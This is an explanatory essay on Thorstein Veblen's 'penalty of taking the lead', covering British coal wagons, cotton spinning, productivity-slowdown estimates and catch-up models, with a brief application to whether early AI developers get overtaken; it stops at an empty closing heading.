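# Veblen's "penalty of taking the lead" and whether early AI leaders get overtaken

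## What Veblen argued about Britain and Germany

The "penalty of taking the lead" is the idea that the first country to industrialise later bears costs that its followers escape, because its early equipment and business habits fit one another and nobody can replace them piece by piece. The American economist and social critic Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929) developed it to explain why Germany, which industrialised decades after Britain, seemed by 1914 to be doing better with much the same technology. Economic historians have argued ever since about whether Britain suffered such a penalty. A similar question now is whether being first burdens the companies and countries that build the most capable AI models with costs that later entrants avoid, and whether that would be enough for a later entrant to pass them.

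Thorstein Veblen, best known for *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), was teaching at the University of Missouri when Macmillan published his *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution*, which *The Collected Works of Thorstein Veblen* dates to June 1915. Most of the book compares the cultural development of the English-speaking and German-speaking peoples, and the war then under way plays little part in it. The passage that economic historians remember takes up only a few pages of chapter IV, "The Case of England".

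The usual phrase is the title of a short chapter, "On the Penalty of Taking the Lead", in Veblen (2015), an anthology of his writings. In chapter IV his wording was slightly different: the British were "paying the penalty for having been thrown into the lead". Unlike "taking", "thrown" does not suggest a choice, and Veblen said in the same passage that the British had committed no technical sin.

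### How a whole system goes out of date

Some obsolete equipment can be replaced on its own. A mill owner whose machine is slower than the newest model can scrap it and buy the newest without changing anything else in the mill. Competition pushes owners to do this fairly quickly, since those who delay lose money to competitors who upgrade sooner.

Veblen argued that people in a long-growing industrial system will have committed more than once to a scale of equipment and a timetable of work that were adequate when they chose them. Engineers settle the length of a railway siding or the depth of a dock, and other people then build to match. Later, traffic grows, partly because the system has succeeded, and inventors find ways to do the same work on a larger scale or at a faster pace. The old dimensions are then wrong in many places at once. The later term for this is systemic obsolescence, meaning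 that a whole system of equipment falls out of date together.

Small improvements do not solve the problem, because each new part has to fit the old parts around it. An owner who replaces one piece must buy one made to the old dimensions, which renews the commitment to the old design. Economists now call this need for parts to fit together "interrelatedness", and it means that changing one part alone brings little or no gain.

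Veblen's example was the British goods wagon. American observers, and later German ones, had been struck by what he called the "silly little bobtailed carriages" of British freight traffic. He granted that these wagons had been good enough in their day. But the terminals, tracks and shunting arrangements all suited small wagons, and the roadbed, rails and engines had been solidly built for the traffic of an earlier time. A company that bought large wagons would have had nowhere convenient to load, turn or unload them. Historians have since disputed whether the small wagons were inefficient. Veblen thought towns, roads, factories and harbours had the same problem, though mostly to a lesser degree. People had patched and adapted them, which he took as a sign that nobody was able or willing to start afresh.

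He also mentioned Britain's railway gauge, which he considered too narrow, "like those of other countries". This is a weaker example than the wagons. If the followers copied the narrow gauge, they bear the same cost as Britain and gain no advantage from building later. The gauge is still an example of lock-in, an arrangement that persists because switching is too costly or too hard to coordinate.

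Finally, Veblen argued that businessmen decide whether to replace old equipment by looking at their own profits, even though the community as a whole might well profit from replacing all of it. As long as every British firm works within the same outdated system, the system puts none at a disadvantage to another, and no firm can gain an advantage by changing alone, so he concluded that no one looks for a remedy.

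Veblen also argued that these businessmen were conservative and mostly knew little about technology. If ignorance kept them from modernising, a well-informed owner would have modernised and prospered, but if the system's interrelated parts locked owners in, even a well-informed one would have left things as they were. Veblen did not separate these two explanations, and he gave no cost figures, for the wagons or anything else, that would distinguish them.

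Veblen applied the penalty to spending habits as well as machinery. Much of chapter IV deals with how a long period of wealth had changed those habits in England, where sport and the upkeep of gentlemen were prominent expenses. In his account, a rich and settled country comes to treat a great deal of waste as necessary to a decent life. This is consistent with his earlier work, but such waste results from having been rich for a long time, and a country could develop it without being the first to industrialise.

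### What Germany took over and what it left behind

The other half of Veblen's argument is about borrowing. He laid the groundwork for it in chapter II, where he discussed the early peoples of the Baltic. He argued that a technique grows up in its home country surrounded by customs, ceremonies and restrictions that have nothing to do with how it works. Borrowers usually take the technique and leave most of these behind, so they may get more out of it than the people who devised it.

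In Chapter VI, Veblen applies this to Germany. German industrialists took over machine industry after the British had worked out its methods at their own expense. They had no old plant to protect and no old trade connections to respect, so they could install the best equipment then available, while British firms had to compromise between that and what had been best some decades earlier. They could choose sites that suited present needs, regardless of where a canal or a market town had been. They could also pick managers for their grasp of industry, because Germany had fewer established business habits for managers to fit into. Veblen also emphasised that German workers were literate, plentiful and cheap, and that machine technology rests on general principles that schools and books can teach, whereas a handicraft takes years to learn from a master.

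Veblen pointed out that the English had themselves been borrowers in the Elizabethan period, when they were behind the Continent in the industrial arts and adopted what Continental craftsmen had developed. This helps his case in one respect, because it shows that the advantage of borrowing recurs and isn't peculiar to Germany. It also shows that a country can go from borrower to leader and then stay in front for a very long time.

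Later writers took up the two halves of Veblen's argument separately. In 1937 the Dutch historian Jan Romein wrote of the "handicap of a head start". His best-known example was London, which still had gas street lamps when other cities had switched to electricity. Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1952) that backwardness has advantages, because a late industrialiser can borrow the most modern methods at once and grow in a spurt, provided banks or the state supply the capital and organisation it lacks.

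### Veblen's own qualifications

Immediately after naming the penalty, Veblen warned against supposing that the lead had brought Britain nothing but pains, a caution that accounts of the penalty often leave out. He thought British shortcomings were visible mainly in comparison with what the British might have been doing but for "the restraining dead hand of their past achievement", and with what the Germans were doing with English knowledge. Neither comparison implies that Britain would have been richer had it industrialised later. It had enjoyed several generations of income from the machines that were now out of date.

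He also ranked know-how well above equipment. Machines, he wrote, take only labour to make, whereas a people needs ages of experience to acquire technical proficiency. His proof was Germany, which had begun with little industrial equipment and caught up rapidly once it had the knowledge. This limits the penalty a good deal, because if skill and knowledge are the larger part of a country's productive wealth, a pioneer with old machines and a skilled population still has most of that wealth. It is in danger only if followers can acquire the knowledge much faster than the pioneer can replace the machines.

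By Veblen's own account, Germany's advantage was already narrowing. Germans had not yet had time to develop the expensive tastes he saw in England, but he expected them to. His reasoning about equipment also implies that the advantage would shrink, since a steelworks laid out in 1885 is itself a commitment to a scale and a site. The concluding chapter VIII gives another reason why the German position was temporary. The imperial state needed machine industry for its power, but work with machines gradually erodes the habits of loyalty on which a dynasty depends, so such a state could not survive in the long run with or without the industry. That forecast concerns the German state and has little bearing on German costs. Veblen estimated the length of the phase in "The Opportunity of Japan", a short essay of the same year, where he argued that Japan would have to use its combination of borrowed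 industry and old loyalties within about one generation.

### When an old plant is a penalty and when it is not

Old equipment alone does not show that a country's early lead has put it at a disadvantage. Suppose a pioneer's plant costs 8 a ton to run. The original purchase price is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover, so it has no bearing on whether to keep the plant. The full capital cost of a replacement does count, because the owner has not yet spent that money.

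| Choice | Running cost per ton | Capital cost still to pay, per ton | Total per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plant | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Buy a better single plant | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Complete new system, adopted by every owner | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| New system's equipment, bought by one owner alone | 8 | 3 | 11 |

When only a single plant is involved, the pioneer suffers no penalty, even though the newcomer has the more modern factory. The old plant costs 8 a ton to run and the new one costs 5, so a visiting engineer would call the pioneer backward. But the new plant costs 9 a ton once the cost of building it is included, so the pioneer is right to keep the old one. The newcomer has no old plant and must pay the 9. The pioneer therefore produces each ton for 1 less than the newcomer until the old plant wears out, when their costs become equal.

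The complete system, by contrast, would cost 7 a ton including capital, less than the 8 it costs to run the old plant. But it saves nothing until every owner has changed. An owner who switches alone pays 3 a ton for equipment that must still work with everyone else's old equipment, so the running cost stays at 8 and the total rises to 11. Each owner sensibly waits, and the country keeps producing at 8, while a newcomer who builds the whole system from nothing produces at 7. The difference of 1 a ton is the penalty of the lead, the extra cost a pioneer bears because its early equipment and arrangements are hard to replace.

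Nobody in this second case has to be stupid or lazy. If one company owned everything, it would compare 7 with 8 and rebuild. But it might still refuse if clearing away the old system cost another 2 a ton, raising the pioneer's cost of changing to 9. The newcomer, with nothing to clear, would still produce at 7. So divided ownership is the most obvious way a penalty can arise, but a single owner can also be stuck with the old system.

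On these figures, a penalty would probably last longest in industries that face no competition from imports. If the newcomer can ship goods to the pioneer's market and sell them for a little over 7, the pioneer's firms can no longer cover a running cost of 8, and they must agree on a change or close. Railways don't face this pressure because train journeys can't be imported, so Veblen's example may have been better than he knew.

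### Penalty, catch-up and overtaking

A penalty of this kind raises the leader's costs, but it does not determine how the follower fares. The follower may lack the schools or the capital to build the new system, so the leader can go on paying 1 a ton too much and stay comfortably ahead. Catch-up, where the follower grows faster than the leader and the gap narrows, can also happen without a penalty, because copying is quicker than inventing. Suppose that over thirty years output per worker rises from 100 to 130 in the leading country and from 50 to 110 in the follower. The gap has narrowed from 50 to 20, but the follower has not overtaken the leader, which would mean passing the leader's level, and nothing in the figures shows that it will.

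Veblen needed the penalty to explain why a follower might overtake the leader, because borrowing alone would have explained only Germany's catch-up. A country that only copies the leader can at best draw even, and its growth should slow as there is less left to copy. But where the leader knows of a better system and cannot install it, the follower can adopt that system directly and pass the leader in that industry.

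Veblen's argument holds only if four conditions are met together. First, the equipment must be long-lived. If machines wear out in three or four years, the pioneer soon has to buy new ones on the same terms as everybody else. Second, the parts of the equipment must be interrelated, or the owners can modernise one item at a time and only details will ever be obsolete. Third, the owners must be divided, or unwilling to modernise for some other reason, such as habit or the cost of clearing away what is there. Fourth, followers must be able to borrow the knowledge cheaply. If they have to repeat the pioneer's experiments, they may spend several times as much on learning as they save on old plant. Veblen thought that this last condition held for machine industry because schools could teach its principles. This presupposes a country with schools able to do so, which is part of what the economic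 historian Moses Abramovitz later called social capability.

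## Evidence from British industry before 1939

Veblen gave no cost figures for his best-known example, the small goods wagon. In the late 1990s two economic historians calculated figures for coal traffic and reached opposite conclusions about whether the wagons had cost Britain much.

### The coal-wagon dispute

Van Vleck (1997), in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, argued that critics of the small wagons had overlooked the expense of taking coal by road from the station to the customer. Small wagons let the railways leave small loads at many points close to customers. She accepted that this may have raised some railway costs, but it saved money on road delivery, and she concluded that the small wagon was a reasonable choice.

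Scott (1999), in *The Efficiency of Britain's Silly Little Bobtailed Coal Wagons*, rejected both halves of this argument. He presented evidence that few coal users gained from small deliveries, and that the wagons were costly to run because of their size, scattered ownership, antiquated brakes and lubrication, and generally poor condition. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reports Scott's estimates in a survey of path dependence, the lasting influence of past choices on present ones. Scott estimated that replacing the wagons and related equipment with a modern system under railway ownership would have cut railway operating costs by about 56% and earned a social return of about 24%. The 56% presumably refers to the cost of carrying coal, since new wagons could not halve the cost of running a whole railway. A social return counts gains and costs to everybody, and 24% is high enough that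 the country as a whole should have replaced the system.

The railways' own return would have been much lower, because they didn't own nearly half the country's wagons. Hansard (1944) records about 600,000 private wagons against 660,000 belonging to the railway companies. According to Arkell's *Private Owner Wagons (Pre 1948)*, the private owners ranged from collieries with thousands of wagons to local merchants with only one. Private ownership had suited both sides in the mid-nineteenth century, when regulators gave wagon owners legal rights to protect them from opportunism by the railways. By the early twentieth century, those rights meant that a railway had to haul even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the old wagons.

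Some invented figures show how these obstacles combine. Suppose a complete replacement costs £100 million and saves £24 million a year, a social return of 24%. If the railways must also pay the wagon owners £100 million in compensation, they spend £200 million for the same saving and earn 12%. The social return hardly changes, because the compensation is mostly a transfer from the railways to the wagon owners. If the saving is only £6 million a year while many old wagons are still running, the railways earn 3% in those years, which is too little for a board to approve the investment.

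Scott's 1999 article described the savings as "outweighed by the high sunk costs" of the existing stock, which is confusing because sunk costs should not affect the decision. Scott's *Path Dependence and Britain's "Coal Wagon Problem"* (2001) explained more clearly that interrelatedness ruled out gradual change, and that the need to compensate private owners made wholesale change financially unattractive.

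Van Vleck defended her position against Scott in *In Defense (Again) of "Silly Little Bobtailed" Coal Wagons* (1999). Puffert attributes her lower estimate of the possible savings largely to her assumption that the ownership and regulation of wagons were fixed, whereas Scott allowed both to change. The small wagon may well have been the right choice for a railway manager in 1910, who could change neither, but Parliament could have changed both. Scott's assumption is better for testing Veblen's claim, which was about a whole system that no single firm could fix.

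Owners' purchases in the 1920s support Scott. According to the local history site Warwickshire Railways, in 1923 the Great Western Railway began offering a 5% rebate on coal that travelled in full 20-ton wagons, and the next year it spent £285,000 on 950 such wagons to hire out to particular companies. Yet of the 6,258 new coal and coke wagons registered for private owners in 1926, 6,043 held 12 tons and only 215 held 20 (Hansard, 1927). Owners were still buying new wagons to the old dimensions, as Veblen's reasoning would suggest, so the small wagon did not survive merely because old ones were slow to wear out.

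Wagon ownership also varied by region. In a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1924), an MP said that the railways owned the coal wagons in Durham and Northumberland, while those in South Wales were mainly private. If scattered ownership was the obstacle, larger wagons should have arrived earlier in the north-east, and they did. The North Eastern Railway was building 20-ton hopper wagons there in the 1900s.

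However, most of the period sources in Scott's 1999 article date from 1919 or later, and Veblen was writing in 1915. Motor lorries had begun to replace horses and carts in the intervening years, so Van Vleck's point about expensive road delivery was probably stronger before 1914 than in 1930. A return of 24% between the wars also doesn't show that the return was as high in Veblen's day.

After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries. A remedy followed, though somewhat less quickly than Puffert's phrase "followed quickly" suggests. By March 1949 the new British Transport Commission had not applied for ministerial approval of any replacement programme, though the minister added that an ordinary one would not need it (Hansard, 1949). Steamindex's *Background factors*, a page on a railway enthusiasts' site, cites a 1952 decision to build 16-ton wagons,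 which held only a third more than the 12-ton type. The same page gives the price of the private fleet as £43 million, enough to buy about 115,000 of the new wagons. Single ownership ended the bargaining between railways and wagon owners, but the old sidings and loading equipment remained.

Nationalisation also does not show whether anyone could have solved the problem earlier at a reasonable cost. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis count an arrangement as inefficient only if somebody could have improved it for less than the improvement was worth. Puffert notes that Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership rules, so the case may not meet that test. It is still good evidence of a penalty in Veblen's sense, because a country building its coal railways from scratch would not have had to buy out half a million private wagons.

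British coal mines had a similar difficulty underground. Scott (2006), in *Path Dependence, Fragmented Property Rights and the Slow Diffusion of High Throughput Technologies*, found that mining companies between the wars could not concentrate their workings or install the large haulage systems behind rapid productivity growth on the Continent, because many landowners held the rights to the coal. Here foreign producers did gain on Britain in a product they could export. But private mineral rights came from English property law, and Britain might have had them even if it had industrialised late.

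### Track gauge

Veblen's other railway example, the narrow gauge, does not support his argument. The standard distance of 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails comes from a mining tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. He used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for early railways in Europe and North America. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. According to Puffert, many railway engineers today would choose a broader gauge if they could start over, but do not think the gain would justify the cost of converting.

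Germany and the United States copied Britain's railway gauge, so it gave neither country an advantage over Britain. Their copying also counts against Veblen's account of borrowing, because in this case the followers adopted the leader's unhelpful habit as well as its locomotives.

American railways began with a worse gauge problem than Britain's. By the 1870s six gauges were in wide use in North America, whereas Britain's main exception to the standard gauge was the Great Western, which kept some broad-gauge track until 1892. Once demand for long-distance traffic grew, North American railways merged into larger systems, cooperated with one another and settled on a single gauge fairly quickly. Owners who expect to gain from each other's traffic can sometimes coordinate without government compulsion.

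### Whether old plant can make its owner worse off

Economists debated the logic of the penalty long before anyone estimated the cost of the wagons. Marvin Frankel argued in a 1955 article in the *American Economic Review* that an industry's equipment becomes more interrelated as the industry matures, so an improvement that would be profitable in a new factory may not be profitable in an old one. He thought this helped explain why British industries such as cotton and steel were slow to modernise.

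Donald Gordon replied in the same journal the following year that owners are free to replace an old factory, so those who keep one must find that cheaper. On this view, Frankel had explained why British factories looked old-fashioned but had not shown that they left their owners worse off. The objection is a good one where a single firm owns all the interrelated parts and can remove them at little cost.

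In the 1960s, Charles Kindleberger accepted that interrelatedness alone was not enough and emphasized divided ownership. If one firm owns the wagons and another the track, the firm that pays for a change may not be the one that gains from it, and no single owner weighs all the costs against all the benefits, as Gordon assumed. The wagon evidence fits Kindleberger's version best. It gives little support to Frankel's broader claim, because it does not show that a unified railway would have had the same difficulty changing.

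### Ring spinning in Lancashire

The cotton industry, which sold most of its output abroad, offers a second test. Lancashire's spinning mills relied on the mule, which draws out and twists the yarn, then winds it on in a separate movement, and usually needed a skilled man to run it. The newer ring frame did all of this in one continuous motion and could be run by less skilled workers. In 1913 rings made up about 19% of Britain's cotton spindles, compared with about 87% in the United States.

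Lars Sandberg argued in 1969 that Lancashire's spinners made the right financial choice when they kept their spinning mules instead of switching to rings. Rings put more strain on the thread, so they needed longer, more expensive cotton to spin fine yarn, and Lancashire spun a great deal of fine yarn. The saving in wages often did not cover the extra cost of the cotton. If Sandberg was right, Lancashire suffered no penalty for using older machines.

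William Lazonick replied in 1981 that this left out how the industry was organised. Lancashire's spinners and weavers were mostly separate firms, often in different towns. Ring frames wound yarn on heavy wooden bobbins, which the spinner had to send to the weaver and get back again, whereas mule yarn travelled with much less weight. A firm that spun and wove under one roof avoided most of this cost. Like Kindleberger, Lazonick argued that the arrangement of firms that had served an early industry well made the next machine less profitable for each of them.

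Timothy Leunig re-examined the question in 2001 with more detailed data and found that the separation of spinning from weaving had done little to slow the adoption of ring frames. This is a serious problem for the penalty explanation, because little besides the transport cost would have stopped a well-run spinning firm from buying ring frames when they were profitable.

Lancashire did lose its lead in cotton exports between the wars. Japanese mills, which had adopted ring spinning almost universally from about 1890, were exporting more cotton cloth than Britain by the mid-1930s. But they also paid far lower wages, and the loss of markets alone doesn't show how much was due to wages and how much to machines. Cotton is therefore much weaker evidence for Veblen's argument than coal wagons are.

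### Whether the national slowdown fits

A penalty in one system could have been real but too small to matter to the whole economy. Suppose moving coal by rail took up 2% of national output and new wagons would have saved 56% of that. The new wagons would have raised output by about 1.1%, a one-time gain. A penalty that stays the same size lowers productivity but doesn't slow its growth. Penalties could explain a lasting national slowdown only if they were common across the economy and kept getting worse, which no study of a single industry can establish.

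Historians call the supposed turning point in British productivity growth before 1914 the climacteric. E. H. Phelps Brown and S. J. Handfield-Jones placed it in the 1890s in a 1952 article. According to Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, they argued that the gains from steam were running out while electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine had not yet had much effect. D. J. Coppock replied in 1956 that the break came in the 1870s, when he thought the staple industries had largely finished adopting steam power and iron machinery. Neither explanation needs Veblen's penalty, because an economy with perfectly flexible owners would also slow down between one group of inventions and the next.

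Crafts and Mills (2019) revisited the question with better data in *The Pre-1914 UK Productivity Slowdown*. They split growth in output per hour into two parts. The first is the contribution of capital, which is the growth in capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of national income. The remainder is total factor productivity growth, which measures how much more efficiently the country uses its labour and capital together.

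| Growth, % a year | 1856–73 | 1873–99 | 1899–1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.06 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Part due to capital per hour | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Part due to total factor productivity | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Older estimate, output per worker | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

In the estimates that Charles Feinstein and colleagues published in 1982, productivity growth barely changed in the 1870s and fell sharply after 1899. The newer estimates, published in *Sooner than you think* (2020), put the larger fall in the 1870s. Most of the difference comes from counting hours instead of workers. Average annual hours fell by about 10% between the mid-1850s and the mid-1870s, so output per hour rose much faster than output per worker in those years. Hours then hardly changed for the rest of the century.

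Crafts and Mills agreed with Coppock's date but not with his explanation. They estimated that steam added 0.41 percentage points a year to industrial productivity growth in 1850–70 and 0.51 in 1870–1910, so its contribution was still rising when Coppock thought it had run out. Total factor productivity did not grow between 1899 and 1907, then grew by 0.99% a year up to 1913. A slowdown caused by old docks and railways would probably not have ended so quickly.

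They also reported that agriculture and mining accounted for almost 95% of the fall in productivity growth after 1873. That would weaken Veblen's argument, which concerned machine industry and transport, although the underground haulage problem may have contributed to mining's share. But the figure uses output per worker, and growth on that measure fell only from about 1.3% to 1.2% a year. It does not show which sectors produced the much bigger fall in the growth of output per hour.

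American productivity growth sped up over the same years. Crafts cites estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.4% a year in 1855–90 and 1.3% a year in 1890–1905. Because of that acceleration, Britain would have lost ground to the United States even if its own growth had held steady.

### Who overtook Britain, and in which sectors

*How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (Broadberry, 1998) compared output per worker in the three countries sector by sector. Broadberry concluded that the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of agriculture and by raising their productivity in services relative to Britain's. Manufacturing, the subject of most writing on British decline, mattered less. The figures below come from an updated version in *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022), with the British level set at 100 in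 each year.

| Output per worker (UK = 100) | Agriculture | Industry | Services | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1869/71 | 87 | 154 | 86 | 90 |
| United States, 1909/11 | 103 | 193 | 107 | 118 |
| United States, 1950 | 126 | 244 | 141 | 167 |
| United States, 1990 | 151 | 163 | 130 | 133 |
| Germany, 1871 | 56 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| Germany, 1911 | 67 | 128 | 73 | 76 |
| Germany, 1950 | 41 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
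| Germany, 1973 | 51 | 121 | 120 | 114 |
| Germany, 1990 | 75 | 111 | 135 | 125 |

The United States passed Britain in overall output per worker in the 1890s, although *Changing Economic Leadership*, by Frankema, Woltjer and Smits, suggests an earlier date. In *Labor Productivity in Britain and America During the Nineteenth Century*, Broadberry and Irwin found a substantial American lead in industry by 1840, when much of Britain's factory equipment was still fairly new. The usual explanation is that America had plentiful land and raw materials but scarce labour, which made it worth using more machinery per worker. America at first trailed overall because half its workers were still on farms in 1870, compared with 22% in Britain, and because British services were more productive.

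Germany is the more important case because it was Veblen's example. When he wrote, it had only partly caught up with Britain. In 1911 German output per worker was still about three-quarters of the British level. Broadberry (2001), in *Openness and Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870–1990*, dates the overtaking to the mid-1960s. By then two world wars had intervened, and much of the plant Veblen had in mind must have been scrapped.

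But Broadberry's summary understates what happened in industry before 1914. From 1870 to 1990, industrial productivity in Germany and America ended up not very far from where it had started relative to Britain's. But between 1871 and 1911, the period Veblen was writing about, German industrial productivity rose from 92 to 128 percent of the British level. If the estimate is right, visitors who thought German factories had moved ahead were correct. Germany as a whole remained behind because more than six in ten of its workers were in agriculture and services, where output per worker was much lower than in Britain. Not everyone accepts the industrial figure. Broadberry and Burhop describe earlier work by Rainer Fremdling that put German industrial productivity well below the British level before the First World War.

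Another reason not to dismiss industry is that, as Broadberry points out, when a manufacturer falls too far behind, imports replace its goods and it drops out of the productivity figures. A penalty could therefore have closed British factories while leaving average productivity in the surviving ones quite respectable. Railways and shops faced little competition from imports. Broadberry counts transport as a service, which puts the coal wagons in the sector he considers most important. But British services as a whole were still well ahead of German ones in 1950, after the railways had used small wagons for about a century.

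## Growth statistics and models of catching up and overtaking

Germany did not pass Britain until the 1960s, but they are only one pair of countries. Records for larger groups show that followers often gain on a leader but rarely pass it. Abramovitz (1986) gave the idea of catch-up its best-known form in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, and then asked why leaders sometimes lose their place.

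### Abramovitz's catch-up hypothesis

Abramovitz started from the age of a country's equipment. When a factory owner in the leading country scraps a twenty-year-old machine, the replacement brings twenty years of progress. An owner in a follower country may scrap a machine of the same age that was already thirty years out of date when the firm bought it, so the replacement brings fifty years of progress. The further behind a country is, the more it can gain this way, so the gains shrink as it catches up. Followers can also copy better methods of organisation and move underemployed farm workers into industry.

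The leader in this account suffers no penalty and grows more slowly only because it has nobody to copy.

Whether a follower uses its opportunity to catch up depends above all on what Abramovitz called social capability. This includes technical competence (roughly measured by years of schooling), experience of running large firms, financial markets that can raise capital for them, openness to new firms, and weak vested interests. A country's potential to catch up is greatest when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". How fast it realises that potential depends on how freely knowledge spreads, how easily workers change jobs and regions, and whether demand and investment remain strong.

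Abramovitz admitted that nobody knew quite what social capability was or how to measure it. This is a weakness, because one can always say that a country that failed to catch up must have lacked social capability.

He tested the hypothesis on the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The figures below are rank correlations between countries' starting levels and their later growth. A value of −1 would mean that countries with lower starting levels always grew faster, and 0 would mean no relation.

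| Period | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | −0.59 |
| 1913–1938 | −0.70 |
| 1938–1950 | +0.48 |
| 1950–1979 | −0.92 |
| 1870–1979 | −0.97 |

The relation is almost perfect over the whole period, but its strength varied greatly within it. Before 1913, many followers still lacked the schools and large firms they needed to catch up. Two wars and the Depression then held them back, and the average gap behind the United States grew by 39% between 1938 and 1950. A large gap, adequate social capability and favourable conditions coincided only after 1950.

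The followers mostly converged on one another. The spread of productivity among the 15 countries other than the United States fell by more than two-thirds, but on average they made no net gain on the United States in over a century. Abramovitz thought even this overstated their progress, because plentiful land had given the United States much of its advantage in 1870 and mattered far less by 1979. The others must therefore have declined relative to the United States in technology and equipment.

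### Whether poorer countries catch up in general

Baumol's *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (1986) used the same 16 countries and fitted a line relating growth to output per hour in 1870. On that line, a country that started with twice the output per hour of another grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly. Australia had the highest output per hour in 1870, about eight times that of Japan, which had the lowest. By 1979 the United States had the highest, but it was only about twice Japan's. The starting level alone accounted for 88% of the variation in growth rates, which seemed to leave little for national policy to explain.

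Baumol warned against taking the close fit between countries' starting levels and their later growth too seriously. If every country had finished at the same level, the fit would have been perfect by arithmetic, since countries that started lower must have grown faster to get there. An 1870 estimate that is too low also makes later growth look too high.

In a comment on Baumol's paper, also titled *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, De Long (1988) used the first of these points to challenge the whole result. Maddison had compiled data for countries that were rich in his own day, so the sample included poor countries that had since become rich but excluded once-promising countries that had stagnated. De Long instead chose countries that had looked well off in 1870, which added Argentina, Chile, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, among others, and removed Japan. In this sample, most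 of the convergence disappeared.

Baumol had already answered an earlier version of this objection, from the economist Paul Romer, by following the countries that were richest in 1950 or 1960 through to 1980. They still converged, though less strongly. But Abramovitz found catch-up exceptionally strong in those years, so this result is weak evidence of convergence over the century as a whole. Baumol's own wider sample also supports De Long. Across 72 countries between 1950 and 1980, the poorer ones did not grow faster, and the low-income group grew by 1.5% a year per person against 3.1% in the industrialised countries.

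Economists later found a weaker regularity. According to De Long, economies close about 2% of the gap to their own long-run growth paths each year, while the world as a whole grew more unequal. A country's path depends on things like its savings and institutions, so a country can be on its path and still stay poor.

The newest figures are slightly more favourable to catch-up. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026), in *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing*, followed 68 countries with more than 85% of the world's population from 1990 to 2018. They found modest convergence in output per worker across the whole economy, and also within farming and within market services such as trade, transport and finance. They found none in manufacturing, which is surprising because Veblen thought factory methods were the easiest for borrowers to take over.

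An influential 2013 study by Dani Rodrik found strong convergence in manufacturing. Rodrik's data came from surveys that mostly covered registered firms above a certain size, and Herrendorf and colleagues argue that such firms tend to leave informal workers out of their answers. If a survey counts a shrinking share of workers, output per worker appears to rise faster than it did. When Herrendorf and colleagues remove the countries where coverage fell most, Rodrik's result disappears. This evidence suggests that copying a leader's factories is much harder than Veblen thought in 1915.

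### The long American lead

The United States' long lead is evidence against the idea that being first regularly leads to being overtaken. It has had the highest output per worker of any large economy since it passed Britain around the 1890s, though for much of that time it did not grow especially fast. Baumol reports that between 1899 and 1913 output per worker grew more slowly in the United States than in Sweden, France, Germany, Italy or Japan. A leader can evidently grow more slowly than its followers for decades and stay ahead, provided it starts far enough ahead or wars interrupt their catching up.

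Abramovitz gave three reasons why the American lead lasted so long. The most productive methods of the period needed large markets, much capital and plentiful raw materials, and America had all of these. Many followers were still acquiring the necessary social capability. The First World War then set Europe back and stimulated American growth. The first reason qualifies the idea of catch-up, because a follower can understand a method and still be too small to use it profitably.

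Moses Abramovitz thought leaders could be overtaken. Britain fell ten places in Maddison's rankings between 1870 and 1979, whereas simple catch-up predicts no changes of rank. He argued that followers may take over a leader's export markets, and that industries that stop expanding find it harder to improve. Rich countries may also build up interest groups that resist change. He took seriously the possibility that Veblen's interlocking equipment contributed to Britain's slowdown, but considered its role unsettled. But he noted that a leader can start borrowing from rivals that move ahead in some industries, and that a strong base in science and education decays slowly. He cited a 1963 article by Edward Ames and Nathan Rosenberg, who were not persuaded by arguments that ageing dooms early leaders and thought the outcome depended on circumstances.

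Japan's output per hour never reached the American level, although when Abramovitz wrote, many people expected Japan to take the lead, and some economists still did in 1993. Japan had grown very fast while there was much to copy, and observers who extended the trend past the point of equality were assuming that this growth would continue once there was no longer much to copy.

### Why copying does not produce overtaking

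A small model makes the difference exact. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let the leader's technology grow at a rate g, and let the follower close the gap at a rate λ (lambda). Logarithms are convenient here because equal steps stand for equal proportions: a gap of 0.5 means that the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.65, and a gap of 1 means a factor of about 2.7. If D is the gap, then

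change in D per year = g − λD

The leader's progress adds g to the gap, D, each year, and copying removes λD. While the gap is wide, copying removes more than the leader adds, so the follower catches up. The gap stops narrowing when the two amounts are equal, at D = g/λ. The leader takes 1/λ years to advance by that amount, so the follower then stays 1/λ years behind.

| Leader's growth, g | Copying rate, λ | Delay | Leader's level ÷ follower's |
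|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 years | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 months | 2.7 |

The first row uses rates similar to those economists find for countries. The other two rows suit a very fast-changing technology such as AI, where followers trail by months. A short delay can still leave a large gap. When the leader's growth rate doubles from 1 to 2, the follower remains six months behind, but the leader's level rises from 1.65 to 2.7 times the follower's. A fifty-year delay with slow growth produces the same ratio of 2.7.

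A follower that only copies never overtakes the leader, however fast it copies, because if it drew level it would have nothing left to copy. Even if the leader stopped improving, the gap would only shrink towards zero.

Veblen's penalty can change this result. If the leader's old equipment reduces its output by more than the gap, a follower without that equipment produces more than the leader. The reduction would have to exceed 39% of the leader's potential output in the second row of the table, and 63% in the third. A penalty big enough to put the follower ahead in a slow-moving industry may be far too small to do so in a fast-moving one. The other way for the follower to overtake the leader is to make its own inventions faster than the leader does.

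### How a new technology can reverse the order

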